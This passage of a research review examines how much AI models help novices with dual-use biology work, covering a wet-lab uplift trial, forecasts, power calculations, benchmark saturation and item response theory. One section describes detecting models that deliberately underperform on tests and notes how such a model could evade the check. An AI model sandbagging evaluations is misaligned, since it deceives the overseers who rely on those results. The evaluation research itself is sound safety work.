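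The five tasks together modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using low-risk materials. Three formed the core sequence: cell culture, molecular cloning and the production of a virus that cannot reproduce by itself. The other two were accurate pipetting and measuring RNA. The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues chose in advance, was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group each one came from.

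Four people in the AI group completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
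| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

None of these differences is statistically significant, although cell culture comes close. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group succeeded at cell culture, compared with 63% of the internet group, a statistically significant difference. This result should be treated with some caution because it excludes everyone who dropped out, and because Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without adjusting for the higher chance of a false positive.

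Since so few people finished the core sequence, Hong and colleagues later fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. It estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74–2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69–2.35). The 1.42 estimate averages over tasks with very different room for improvement. In pipetting, the internet group did so well that the ratio would have been only 1.29 even if everyone in the AI group had succeeded.

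Hong and colleagues also divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps. At 21 of these steps, more of the AI group than of the comparison group got that far. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so a few persistent people can put their group ahead at every step. A separate analysis of only the furthest step each person reached gave a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

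The trial also provides data on whether success at one step is independent of success at another. People had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production. If success at cloning had been independent of success at virus production, about 2.2% of the internet group and 2.8% of the AI group would have completed all three core tasks, or roughly two people in each. In fact, five people in the internet group and four in the AI group completed them. With so few people this is only a rough guide, but multiplying the separate success rates would have underestimated how many people completed all three tasks by a factor of two or three.

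The 6.6% figure is not an estimate of how many novices could make a virus. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or connect the tasks into one workflow, and the cloning task was simpler than real cloning work. But a real attempt could last longer than eight weeks and involve people who help one another.

### No effect, or no visible effect

A non-significant result could mean that AI did not help, or that the trial was too small to show that it did. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates. Pilot simulations suggested that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. At those rates, a trial with about 75 people per group would have had a 90% chance of finding a significant difference. The internet group's actual success rate was about a third of the planned one.

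The number of people needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates without and with AI. The value of *z*₁ depends on how strict the significance test is, and *z*₂ depends on the power, which is the chance of detecting a real effect of the stated size. For the usual two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, they are 1.96 and 0.84, so the first factor is about 7.85. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% would therefore take

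*n* = 7.85 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) / 0.066² ≈ 318.

That is about 320 people per group, or 640 in total, more than four times as many as took part. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement and would reduce the requirement to about 250 per group.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 18.8% (planned, core sequence) | 40.4% | 67 |
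| 55.3% (observed, cell culture) | 68.8% | 199 |
| 6.6% (observed, core sequence) | 13.2%, a doubling | 318 |
| 6.6% (observed, core sequence) | 9.2%, a 1.4-fold increase | about 1,640 |

If AI increases success on the core sequence by a factor of about 1.4, as the later analysis suggests, hardly any affordable trial would detect it by counting only completed sequences. A trial measuring success at cell culture would need far fewer participants, because about half of novices succeed at it. Future trials should therefore also measure intermediate outcomes that a reasonable share of participants will reach. These outcomes are further from the harm, so researchers who find uplift on them still have to explain how they relate to completing the whole process.

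Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, which corresponds to an increase in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12.4%. If AI nearly doubled the success rate, a trial like this would therefore fail to detect the effect about two times in three. The trial's power to detect an odds ratio of 3, an increase to about 17.5%, was 73%.

The confidence interval is more useful here than the "not significant" result. An interval of 0.24 to 2.62 means AI could have doubled or halved the success rate, but it excludes a fivefold increase. Whether the trial supports a rule-out therefore depends on how much uplift would be a concern. An evaluator using a trial this way should state the largest acceptable uplift in advance, then check that the whole interval falls below it. This trial would just meet a limit of 2.8×, the figure Anthropic used for written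 plans, but not a limit of 2×.

### What forecasters expected

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the main result before anyone knew it: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| Group | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, with AI |
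|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most forecasters expected AI to help a great deal. By then, according to METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The forecasts suggest that even specialists cannot reliably judge from such benchmark scores how much a model would help a novice in the laboratory.

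The virologists' forecasts were the furthest from the actual success rates, but their two medians imply only a 1.3-fold increase, close to the later estimate for the core sequence. They may mainly have underestimated how hard the work is for beginners. With only 17 virologists, though, this could easily be chance, and Parry and colleagues caution that the differences between groups are noisy.

Three months later, after learning the results, 65 of the 77 again estimated the probability that humans would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, deliberately or by accident. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

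Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters about a hypothetical future trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded. Their median estimate of outbreak risk was then 0.7%, about double the original 0.3%. Anthropic had treated the same fivefold uplift as a significant added risk when it assessed written plans. The forecasters evidently did not expect risk to rise in proportion to laboratory success, perhaps partly because their estimates included accidents, which novices' use of AI might not affect much. The estimated risk of a deliberate attack alone could have more than doubled.

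### A larger effect on computer-based tasks

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison without a laboratory. The researchers, mostly from SecureBio and the data and evaluation company Scale AI, tested 57 novices on eight sets of tasks. Ten novices with backgrounds such as English and philosophy worked on the written questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, did the coding and agent tasks, typically one each. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, and those using AI had access to several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4.

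Access to AI had a large effect, raising novices' accuracy by a factor of about 3.5, from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* repeats that description, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, not a ratio of accuracies.

| Test | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
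| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| One coding task from ABC-Bench | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Novices with AI outscored experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests with an expert baseline. The exception was the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, where experts scored 32.5% and novices with AI scored 25.3%.

AI models often scored even higher alone than with a novice. On the molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49.2%, almost twice the score of novices with AI. On LAB-Bench, the best model scored 60.5% and novices with AI scored 42.2%. On the pathogen test, AI alone averaged 41.1%, about the same as novices with AI. But novices with AI did better than the best model alone on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions (27.8% versus 21.1%). A model's own score can therefore overestimate or underestimate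 what a novice would achieve with it, even on the same task.

The written results come from only ten people. Each answered many questions, which makes the estimate for those ten more precise, but a different ten might use AI much better or worse. Some participants had also evaluated language models before, so they may have known more than most novices about getting good answers.

### Why the two studies differ

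The two studies used models from the same few months, so differences between models probably explain little. Refusals are also an unlikely explanation, because the safety classifiers were switched off in the laboratory trial, and about 90% of the participants who used AI in the in silico study showed no sign of difficulty with safeguards.

Chance could account for part of the gap. On the odds scale that Zhang and colleagues used, the upper limit of the laboratory result is about 3.0, which is just inside their interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The laboratory trial therefore does not rule out an effect as large as the smallest one consistent with the in silico study.

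Another likely reason is the choice of questions. Questions meant to be impossible to answer by searching online, as in the Virology Capabilities Test, give AI a large advantage over the internet almost by design. People who need to grow cells can find written instructions and videos online, so the internet group in a laboratory has many more useful sources. A result from Zhang and colleagues supports this explanation: in Long-Form Virology, they gave every novice the main scientific paper needed for the task, and AI made no clear difference. Evaluators who want to estimate uplift should therefore check how well people answer the same questions with good conventional sources, and avoid selecting only questions that search engines handle badly.

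The laboratory trial's results by task do not fit a simple division between knowledge, which AI can supply, and hands-on skill, which it cannot. The pilot simulations had predicted that AI would raise success at cloning from 58.5% to 85.5% and barely affect cell culture. In the trial, cell culture showed the clearest sign of a benefit and cloning showed none. Hands-on skill, the explanation sceptics would expect, does have some support. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn techniques such as keeping cells free of contamination better from a demonstration than from text.

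The transcripts suggest a reason. Participants successfully got step-by-step instructions for cell culture from the models. For cloning, the models had to analyse DNA sequences and recommend specific materials, and they often got these wrong. The AI group first requested cloning materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates. So wrong advice was part of the problem in a task where the AI's contribution was largely intellectual. Hong and colleagues had chosen these models partly for their benchmark results on cloning problems, so a good score on those problems was a poor guide to whether a novice could get reliable help with this task.

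Novices may also lack the knowledge to notice a wrong answer or ask a useful follow-up question. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes a similar problem in medicine. Chatbots on their own identified the medical condition 95% of the time, but accuracy fell below 35% when people described the same kind of case to them in conversation. In the laboratory trial, people in the AI group became less convinced over the eight weeks that AI was helping them, while people in the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped.

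Participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but their total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process). Forty per cent never uploaded an image, although a photograph could help a model diagnose a problem. Heavier users did not succeed significantly more often at cell culture, which Hong and colleagues take as evidence against a simple relationship between use and success. However, the estimated odds ratio was 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so this is another case where a considerable effect could have gone undetected.

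Participants in the in silico study often scored below the models they were using. About 83% tried to verify the models' answers, and those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Deference would be riskier in the laboratory, where following one wrong recommendation can waste days of work.

Finally, many people in the laboratory trial ran out of time. A written question can be scored as soon as someone answers it, but growing cells or producing a virus takes days, and a failed attempt uses up much of the schedule. If AI mainly helps people start and progress faster, as the results by step suggest, a longer trial might have shown more uplift in completed sequences. It might also have shown less, by giving the internet group time to catch up.

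### Whether benchmark scores predict uplift

The laboratory trial is good evidence that a high benchmark score does not prove a model would enable a novice to succeed at the bench. It cannot show whether models with higher scores provide more uplift, because that would require separate uplift estimates for several models. Participants switched freely between models (OpenAI's accounted for about 42% of the tokens, Google's 33% and Anthropic's 26%), so the trial produced only one overall estimate.

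METR notes that adding a model to a trial is straightforward once researchers have recruited participants. Comparing models within a trial is harder because each model needs its own group of participants. If one model doubled the success rate from 6.6% and another multiplied it by 1.4, telling the two apart would take even more people than detecting the doubling.

SecureBio points out that benchmark scores tend to rise predictably, while usefulness can jump once a model passes some unknown level, as happened with coding agents. A benchmark could therefore rank models correctly and still fail to predict when uplift will begin. To find out which scores matter, SecureBio suggests matching what helped or hindered trial participants to benchmark tasks that test the same thing. This could eventually let evaluators estimate uplift for new models.

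### Applying the results to newer models

A finding of uplift in 2025 would probably still have been relevant in late 2026, because later models are generally more capable, although better safeguards might block some of the help. A failure to find uplift goes out of date much faster. The trial began with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only in the last few weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate, and note that more specialised systems have since reduced errors in sequence analysis.

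If a newer model gave every participant perfect help with cloning and nothing else changed, the AI group's completion of the core sequence could rise from 5.2% to at most 18%, the share of the group that succeeded at virus production. That would be nearly three times the internet group's rate. The actual increase might be smaller because some of those people could still make mistakes at the bench, or larger because people who finished cloning sooner would have more time for the other tasks.

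The internet group's result should last longer because it does not depend on any AI model. METR considers this baseline one of the trial's main contributions, since experts had disagreed about what novices could do without help. But with five successes out of 76, the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 14%. A new trial should recruit its own comparison group, because different participants or small changes to the tasks could easily shift the rate within that range.

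As late as September 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* relied on this trial when discussing uplift in laboratory tasks. Forecasts can only partly make up for the lack of newer results. After learning the 2025 outcome, Parry and colleagues' survey respondents gave a median forecast of 7% for the AI group if researchers repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. If the internet group's rate stayed at 6.6%, 7% would mean almost no uplift. But the respondents had greatly overestimated the first result and may have overcorrected. Parry and colleagues also note that models have improved on benchmarks faster than most forecasters expected.

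The results apply even less directly to people with training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. These experts would also be better at recognising bad advice. Active Site thinks it could extend its method to people with other skill levels, such as PhD students. METR expects trials with teams of experts to be much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success is harder to define for novel research than for an established procedure. It recommends starting pilots now.

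METR's post, by one of the trial's researchers, argues that the main obstacle to more trials is a shortage of people who can run them. The trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. METR compares this with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. The comparison leaves out the low cost of rerunning a benchmark on each new model. METR replies that models now surpass experts on most new benchmarks within months, after which the scores are much less useful for ruling out risk.

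Later trials should be quicker to prepare because researchers can reuse the design. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience of such studies. The solutions they describe include standard task libraries and evaluation systems with recorded versions, which would make it easier to tell whether a change in uplift came from the AI or from the trial.

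Even a faster trial would not fit into a normal release schedule. Developers usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and METR counts four new leading models released during the 2025 trial. METR therefore proposes a trial about every six months to check the benchmarks that developers use in between. This works only if developers can strengthen safeguards after a release, which they cannot do once people have downloaded a model's weights. METR also advises developers to build and test safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since recent classifiers probably took months to develop.

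## Telling when a test has stopped giving information

Even if laboratory trials took place every six months, benchmarks would still have to cover the releases in between. They can do this only while models of different ability get different scores. As models improve, a benchmark gradually stops distinguishing between them, even if nobody changes its questions or scoring.

### How a test reaches its ceiling

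Suppose a model scores 50% on a 100-question test, and each later model makes half as many errors as the one before. The scores rise to 75%, 88%, 94% and 97%, so the gap between successive models shrinks from 25 points to 3 even though each improves by the same proportion. The standard error of that last gap is also about 3 points, so the test is saturated and an evaluator could not use it to tell the two best models apart.

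The practical ceiling is usually below 100%, because some questions have wrong answer keys or no clear answer. Suppose 10 questions in a 200-question test have wrong keys, and a model answers 90% of the other 190 correctly. It scores 85.5%, and about a third of the 29 questions it misses are faulty. A later model that answers 99% of the sound questions scores 94%, and about 10 of the 12 questions it misses are faulty. A developer who waits for a score close to 100% will never replace this test. Evaluators can estimate the practical ceiling by asking specialists to recheck a random sample of questions and subtracting the faulty share from 100%.

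Saturation most limits a test's use for ruling out danger, because that requires a low score. Suppose again that there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and that dangerous models pass the test 99% of the time. A pass raises the chance of danger to 71% if 10% of harmless models also pass, but only to 21% if 95% do. In the second case, a fail would still lower the chance from 20% to about 5%, but hardly any new models fail.

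The pass mark matters more here than the maximum score. If a developer sets the pass mark at the average score of human experts and that average is 22%, the test can stop ruling anything out once models score above 22%, even if most of its questions are still too hard for every model.

### How common saturation is

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study of the problem. It calls a benchmark saturated when the best models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are near the highest anyone could expect. If the best models are indistinguishable at a lower level, the paper calls this stagnation, and a better model may later make the test useful again.

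Their index compares the spread of the top five scores with the uncertainty in those scores:

*S* = exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE.

Here *s*₁ and *s*₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. The index is close to 1 when the top scores are bunched and close to 0 when they are well separated. Of 60 text-only benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high or very high saturation. This share was 43% for benchmarks less than two years old and 55% for benchmarks more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant.

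They also found that larger tests were less saturated, but this is partly built into the index, since more questions mean a smaller standard error. Private tests were no less saturated than public ones, but the sample had only four private tests, too few for a biosecurity evaluator to tell whether secrecy helps a test last.

The index can also be high when there is plenty of room above the top scores. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which introduces the open-weight model Beam, compares 13 such models on the 100 questions of the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. The top five scored between 60% and 61%, which gives an index of more than 0.99. Yet GPT-5.5 had already scored 64.7% when SecureBio tested it in April. This looks like stagnation among open models. The index cannot distinguish stagnation from scores reaching the test's ceiling, because it uses the best score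 so far as a stand-in for that ceiling.

The value of the index also depends on how questions are counted. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions when they calculate the standard error, so a 100-question test counts as having ten. On the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), the index for the top five models in Reflection AI's comparison is 0.93 by this method and 0.47 if all 107 questions count. Akhtar and colleagues found that this choice hardly changed the order of the 60 benchmarks, but only 18% of them stayed in the same category. The index is therefore better for finding the most saturated test in a suite than for deciding whether a particular test is saturated.

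### Item information

Item response theory can show which questions have stopped separating models. The two-parameter model gives the probability that a model with ability θ answers an item correctly:

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

The item's difficulty, *b*, is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Its discrimination, *a*, is how sharply that chance rises as ability increases. When *a* is 1, each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7.

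The information an item provides about a model's ability is

*I* = *a*²*P*(1 − *P*).

An item gives the most information when *P*, the model's probability of success, is 0.5, because the result is then hardest to predict. The information falls towards zero as success or failure becomes certain. Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information.

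In a test of 100 items that all have *a* = 1 and the same difficulty, each item provides 0.25 units of information when the model's ability matches that difficulty. The total is 25 and the standard error is 1/√25 = 0.20. When the model's ability is three units above the difficulty, *P* is about 0.953, so each item provides 0.045 units. The total is about 4.5 and the standard error is 0.47.

| Ability above item difficulty | Expected score | Standard error with 100 items | Items needed for a standard error of 0.20 |
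|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.20 | 100 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.23 | 127 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.31 | 238 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.47 | 553 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.75 | 1,415 |

An evaluator could restore a saturated test's original precision at three units by adding questions of the same kind, but the test would then need more than five times as many questions. Adding harder questions would restore the same precision with fewer.

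Highly discriminating items lose their value fastest. If *a* is 2, the standard error is 0.10 when ability matches difficulty, half that of the original test. When ability is three units above difficulty, it is about 1.0, more than twice the original test's. Keeping only the items that best separate today's models may therefore make a benchmark go out of date sooner. Real benchmarks decline more gradually than these examples because their items vary in difficulty, which is a reason to preserve that spread.

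The formula gives equally low information when a task is far too hard. Reflection AI ran a five-hour written planning exercise in which ten novices used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open-weight model. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero, and one participant earned about 85% of the Kimi group's total. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gave novices material uplift. Because so many participants scored zero and no group worked without AI, the exercise could not have provided much evidence for or against uplift.

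### Where the assumptions fail

Item response theory was built for exams with thousands of test-takers. AI evaluators usually have only a few dozen models, so the estimates can be unstable. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted the two-parameter model to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, which mostly test refusals and truthfulness. To check stability, they split the language models into two halves and fitted each half separately. On one benchmark, the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other half. On another benchmark, the figure was 38%. Adding assumptions about plausible values before fitting raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

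If every model passes an item, or every model fails it, the item's difficulty can't be estimated. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed such items before fitting their statistical model. An evaluator who does the same should report how many were removed, since a growing number of items that every model passes is the clearest sign of saturation.

Models are also more closely related than exam candidates. Seven of the 13 models in Reflection AI's comparison came from three developers, and models from one developer often share training data and methods, so the 13 provide less evidence about an item than 13 unrelated models would. A difficulty estimated from one company's models also may not hold for another's. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) tested for developer effects in a refusal benchmark, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had the required minimum of eight models.

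Another assumption is that, for a model of given ability, success on one item does not affect the chance of success on the next. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) warns that this can be doubtful for AI benchmarks. The 96 questions of World Class Biology are grouped into 46 scenarios of up to six questions each, so a model that misunderstands one scenario could get several questions wrong. In the extreme case where a model gets either all or none of the questions in each scenario right, the test provides about as much information as 46 separate questions, and the true standard error is at least 1.4 times the formula's value.

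The two-parameter model also assumes that no item is answered correctly by guessing. This is nearly true of VCT because of its strict marking, but not of WMDP, where guessing scores 25%. The model doesn't account for wrong answer keys either, and these stop even a perfect AI system from getting every item right. More complex versions can handle both problems, but they have more parameters to estimate from the same few AI systems.

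Researchers disagree about whether a single ability is enough to explain differences in models' scores. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests that it may be, because language models all start by learning to predict internet text. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained 47% of the variation between models on their benchmarks, while three explained 77%. Their benchmarks test both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and models that do better on one tend to do worse on the other, so biology questions might fit a single ability better. Evaluators can check by comparing predictions based on one ability with predictions based on several, as Desai and colleagues did. Ai2, a research institute, has developed BenchMIRT, a method that separates several abilities within a benchmark.

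If troubleshooting and planning are separate abilities, a single estimate of information can be misleading. Evaluators might learn a lot about a model's planning from questions that are too easy to measure its troubleshooting. These problems make the exact standard errors unreliable, but an item that nearly every model passes still cannot distinguish those models from one another.

### RAND's analysis of biology benchmarks

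*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, by Ellison, Lee and colleagues (RAND, August 2026), applies these ideas to biology. It combines item response theory with a taxonomy for interpreting what the tasks measure, to examine what benchmark data can show about the capabilities AI has gained.

They found that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information, but a "discriminating frontier" of tasks still separates models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, matter for real-world risk. That link is a judgement about the tasks, and it would need laboratory evidence before anyone could treat progress on them as progress towards harm. The same was true of the benchmark scores compared with the Active Site trial.

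An overall score can conceal this kind of progress. Suppose every recent model passes the same 140 of a benchmark's 200 tasks, and a new model scores 30 percentage points higher than its predecessor on the other 60. The total rises by only 9 points, say from 82% to 91%. A reader might conclude that progress is slowing as scores approach the maximum, even though the model has improved greatly on the tasks most likely to matter. Developers should therefore report results on the frontier tasks separately.

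A high proportion of the tasks that models still fail are faulty, so specialists should review them before anyone draws conclusions from them. Also, if evaluators choose the tasks that a model missed on one run, some will be tasks it usually gets right, and its score on them will rise on the next run without any gain in ability. Evaluators can avoid this selection effect by using one set of runs to choose the tasks and another to score them.

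### The Virology Capabilities Test since 2025

In June 2025, Ho and Berg found that most publicly described multiple-choice benchmarks for biological risk had rapidly saturated. The exception was VCT, where scores have kept rising since, though more slowly.

| Full test, including images | When released or tested | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists, in their own areas | – | 22.1% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 35% |
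| o3 | April 2025 | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% |
| GPT-5.5, before release | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, before release | Later in 2026 | About 54% |

The scores for o1, o3 and Opus 4.5 come from TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a web page that collects published results. The page does not separate the full test from its text-only part, but these scores appear to be for the full test. They may not all come from identical questions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that the developers of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro used an early version with slightly different questions for their own reports. The last score comes from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. It is for the model without Codex, OpenAI's agent software, and is probably also for the full test.

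SecureBio reports GPT-5.5's score as 52.0% ± 0.3%, after running the test at least ten times. That margin is so small that it must reflect only variation between runs. If the 322 questions are a sample of all the virology problems the test could have included, the standard error is up to 2.8 points. GPT-5.6 Sol's gain of about 2 points is therefore weak evidence of greater skill in virology generally, although comparing the two models question by question could provide stronger evidence.

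Scores on the test rose from 35% to 44% in about four months, then took another year to reach 52%. The remaining questions may be much harder, or scores may be approaching a practical ceiling. The total scores are not enough to tell which, and with so few data points, the apparent slowdown may partly reflect the timing of model releases.

Some developers report results only for the questions without images, which usually suits models that cannot process images. Reflection AI used the 107 text-only questions from a revised version of the test that SecureBio released in July 2026.

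| Text-only part, revised version | Score |
|---|---|
| Specialists | 21.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.4% |
| Inkling 1T | 55.5% |
| Beam | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 50.5% |

Beam and GPT-5.5 both scored 52.0%, but Beam answered 107 questions and GPT-5.5 answered 322, many of which required it to interpret images. The equal scores therefore don't show that the two are equally good at virology. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* found that o3 scored about twice as high as specialists on the text-only part of an earlier version of the test. Because the questions changed between o3's result and GLM-5.2's, the increase in score is also hard to measure precisely.

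The full revised test has 279 questions, 43 fewer than the version GPT-5.5 took. If SecureBio only removed questions, GPT-5.5's score on the remaining questions could be from 45%, if it had answered all 43 removed questions correctly, to 60%, if it had missed them all. Removing faulty questions usually raises scores, so a higher score on the revised version is not by itself evidence of progress.

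### When models pass all the experts

GPT-5.5 outscored every specialist who had taken VCT, which only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before, but it still missed 48% of the questions. Comparing models with these specialists therefore can't show further improvement, even though scores can still rise a lot. A later model that scores 70% will be at the 100th percentile among specialists, the same as GPT-5.5.

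The same thing has happened on other tests, including the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. SecureBio's reference score for specialists on that test is 31%, and all 13 models that Reflection AI tested beat it, scoring from 48.3% to 61%. Checking whether a model outperforms experts therefore doesn't distinguish between these models, even though their scores differ by up to almost 13 points. Akhtar and colleagues likewise argue that a benchmark isn't saturated just because models have reached human level, since it may still separate the models above that level.

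This helps resolve the 2025 disagreement between Anthropic and Ho and Berg about whether VCT was saturated. Anthropic was right that its threshold, the expert average, could no longer rule out risk for its best models, but the test could still measure progress, as Ho and Berg argued and later scores have confirmed. A developer that wants to keep using the test in its decisions needs a higher threshold, justified independently of the expert average.

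Expert baselines are also less precise than they look. SecureBio's specialists often answered only some of the questions. On World Class Biology, GPT-5.5 beat every specialist except one, who had answered only two questions and so could only score 0%, 50% or 100%. Whether a model beats all the experts depends partly on how many took the test, how many questions each one answered, and how hard they tried.

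Evaluators could build a stronger human comparison by letting specialists work in teams or giving them more time, but this would cost more and the comparison might not stay useful for long. Cai expects that evaluations beyond the level of human experts will need entirely new tools. Such tests also need reliable answer keys. When a model that outperforms every available specialist disagrees with the key, a specialist's opinion may not settle which is right, and a harmless experiment might be necessary.

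Another option is to compare models with each other. Reflection AI assessed Beam's biological risk partly this way, and judged its contribution immaterial because its abilities fell within the range of existing open-weight models. This is a reasonable way to estimate what one more release adds. But if each developer compares its model with the latest rival, ten releases that each improve the best score by 2 points would raise it by 20, and each could look immaterial. Developers who use this method should also compare new models with a fixed earlier one.

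### Ceilings on agent tasks

Agent tasks can saturate as quickly as written questions. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that every model tested beat the median expert on all three tasks in ABC-Bench. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on every run of a task that involved designing DNA fragments, and two other models did the same on a task that involved programming a laboratory robot.

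Three open-weight models have since reached the same ceiling, succeeding on every scored attempt at the fragment task in Reflection AI's comparison. However, the task has only ten target sequences. Ten successes out of ten are consistent with a true success rate as low as 74% on new targets, at the 95% confidence level, and running the same ten again does little to narrow that range.

The scoring rule affects how soon a task saturates. Eleven of the 13 models solved all ten targets at least once in three attempts, so that measure hardly separated them. The success rate per attempt still showed differences, with Beam at 82% and the leaders at 100%. On another ABC-Bench task, the best average was only 46%. Evaluators should check each task in a suite separately, because averaging a saturated task with an unsaturated one hides the fact that only one is saturated.

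### Uses for a saturated test

A saturated test can still help rule out risk from models well below the leading ones. A small model that fails questions that every leading model passes probably lacks the relevant knowledge, provided that elicitation was adequate. The same applies to a model whose developer removed hazardous material from its training data. Because an easy benchmark costs little to run, it makes sense to use it as a first screen and keep harder tests for the models that pass.

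Easy questions can also reveal problems with a test run. If a leading model fails questions that its predecessors passed, it may be refusing, putting its answers in the wrong format or deliberately underperforming. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this on a refusal benchmark by telling models to be extremely cautious in some categories or when a certain phrase appeared. They used a statistic that measures how unusual a model's pattern of answers is, which caught at least 80% of these cases but also flagged about 10% of ordinary models. A model that behaved differently on every question could escape this check, so for that case they compared the model's estimated ability with earlier results. Nobody has shown that the method works as well on biological knowledge, where a model might choose its wrong answers more carefully.

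Akhtar and colleagues argue that saturation can be good news when it means that models have mastered a clearly defined task. If the task measures a hazardous ability, evaluators can then stop testing leading models for it and spend their money on the rest of the process. In the earlier eight-step calculation, they could set the chance of success at a saturated step close to 1 and investigate the untested steps.

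Setting a step's probability close to 1 because models score well on a benchmark would be justified only if the benchmark was a valid measure of that step. The models in the Active Site trial did well on cloning questions, yet people who used them were no more successful at cloning. Setting the probability for cloning this way would have greatly overestimated what novices could do.

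## Telling when the methods being tested have changed

A test can also go out of date while scores are still in the middle of its scale. For example, the best models might score 50% on a written test of cloning plans. The questions would still separate strong models from weak ones, so an analysis of item information would not reveal a problem. But if users now give the whole job to an agent that runs design software and corrects its own mistakes, the score is a poor guide to what those users can achieve.

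Evaluators cannot detect this kind of ageing from statistics about scores. They have to reread the written argument that connects a score to a decision and check whether each assumption still describes how people use AI. Five changes have each undermined a different assumption.

| Change | Assumption it breaks | Sign that it has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Models work as agents with tools | A single written answer shows what a model can contribute | The same model's score changes a lot with its tools or software |
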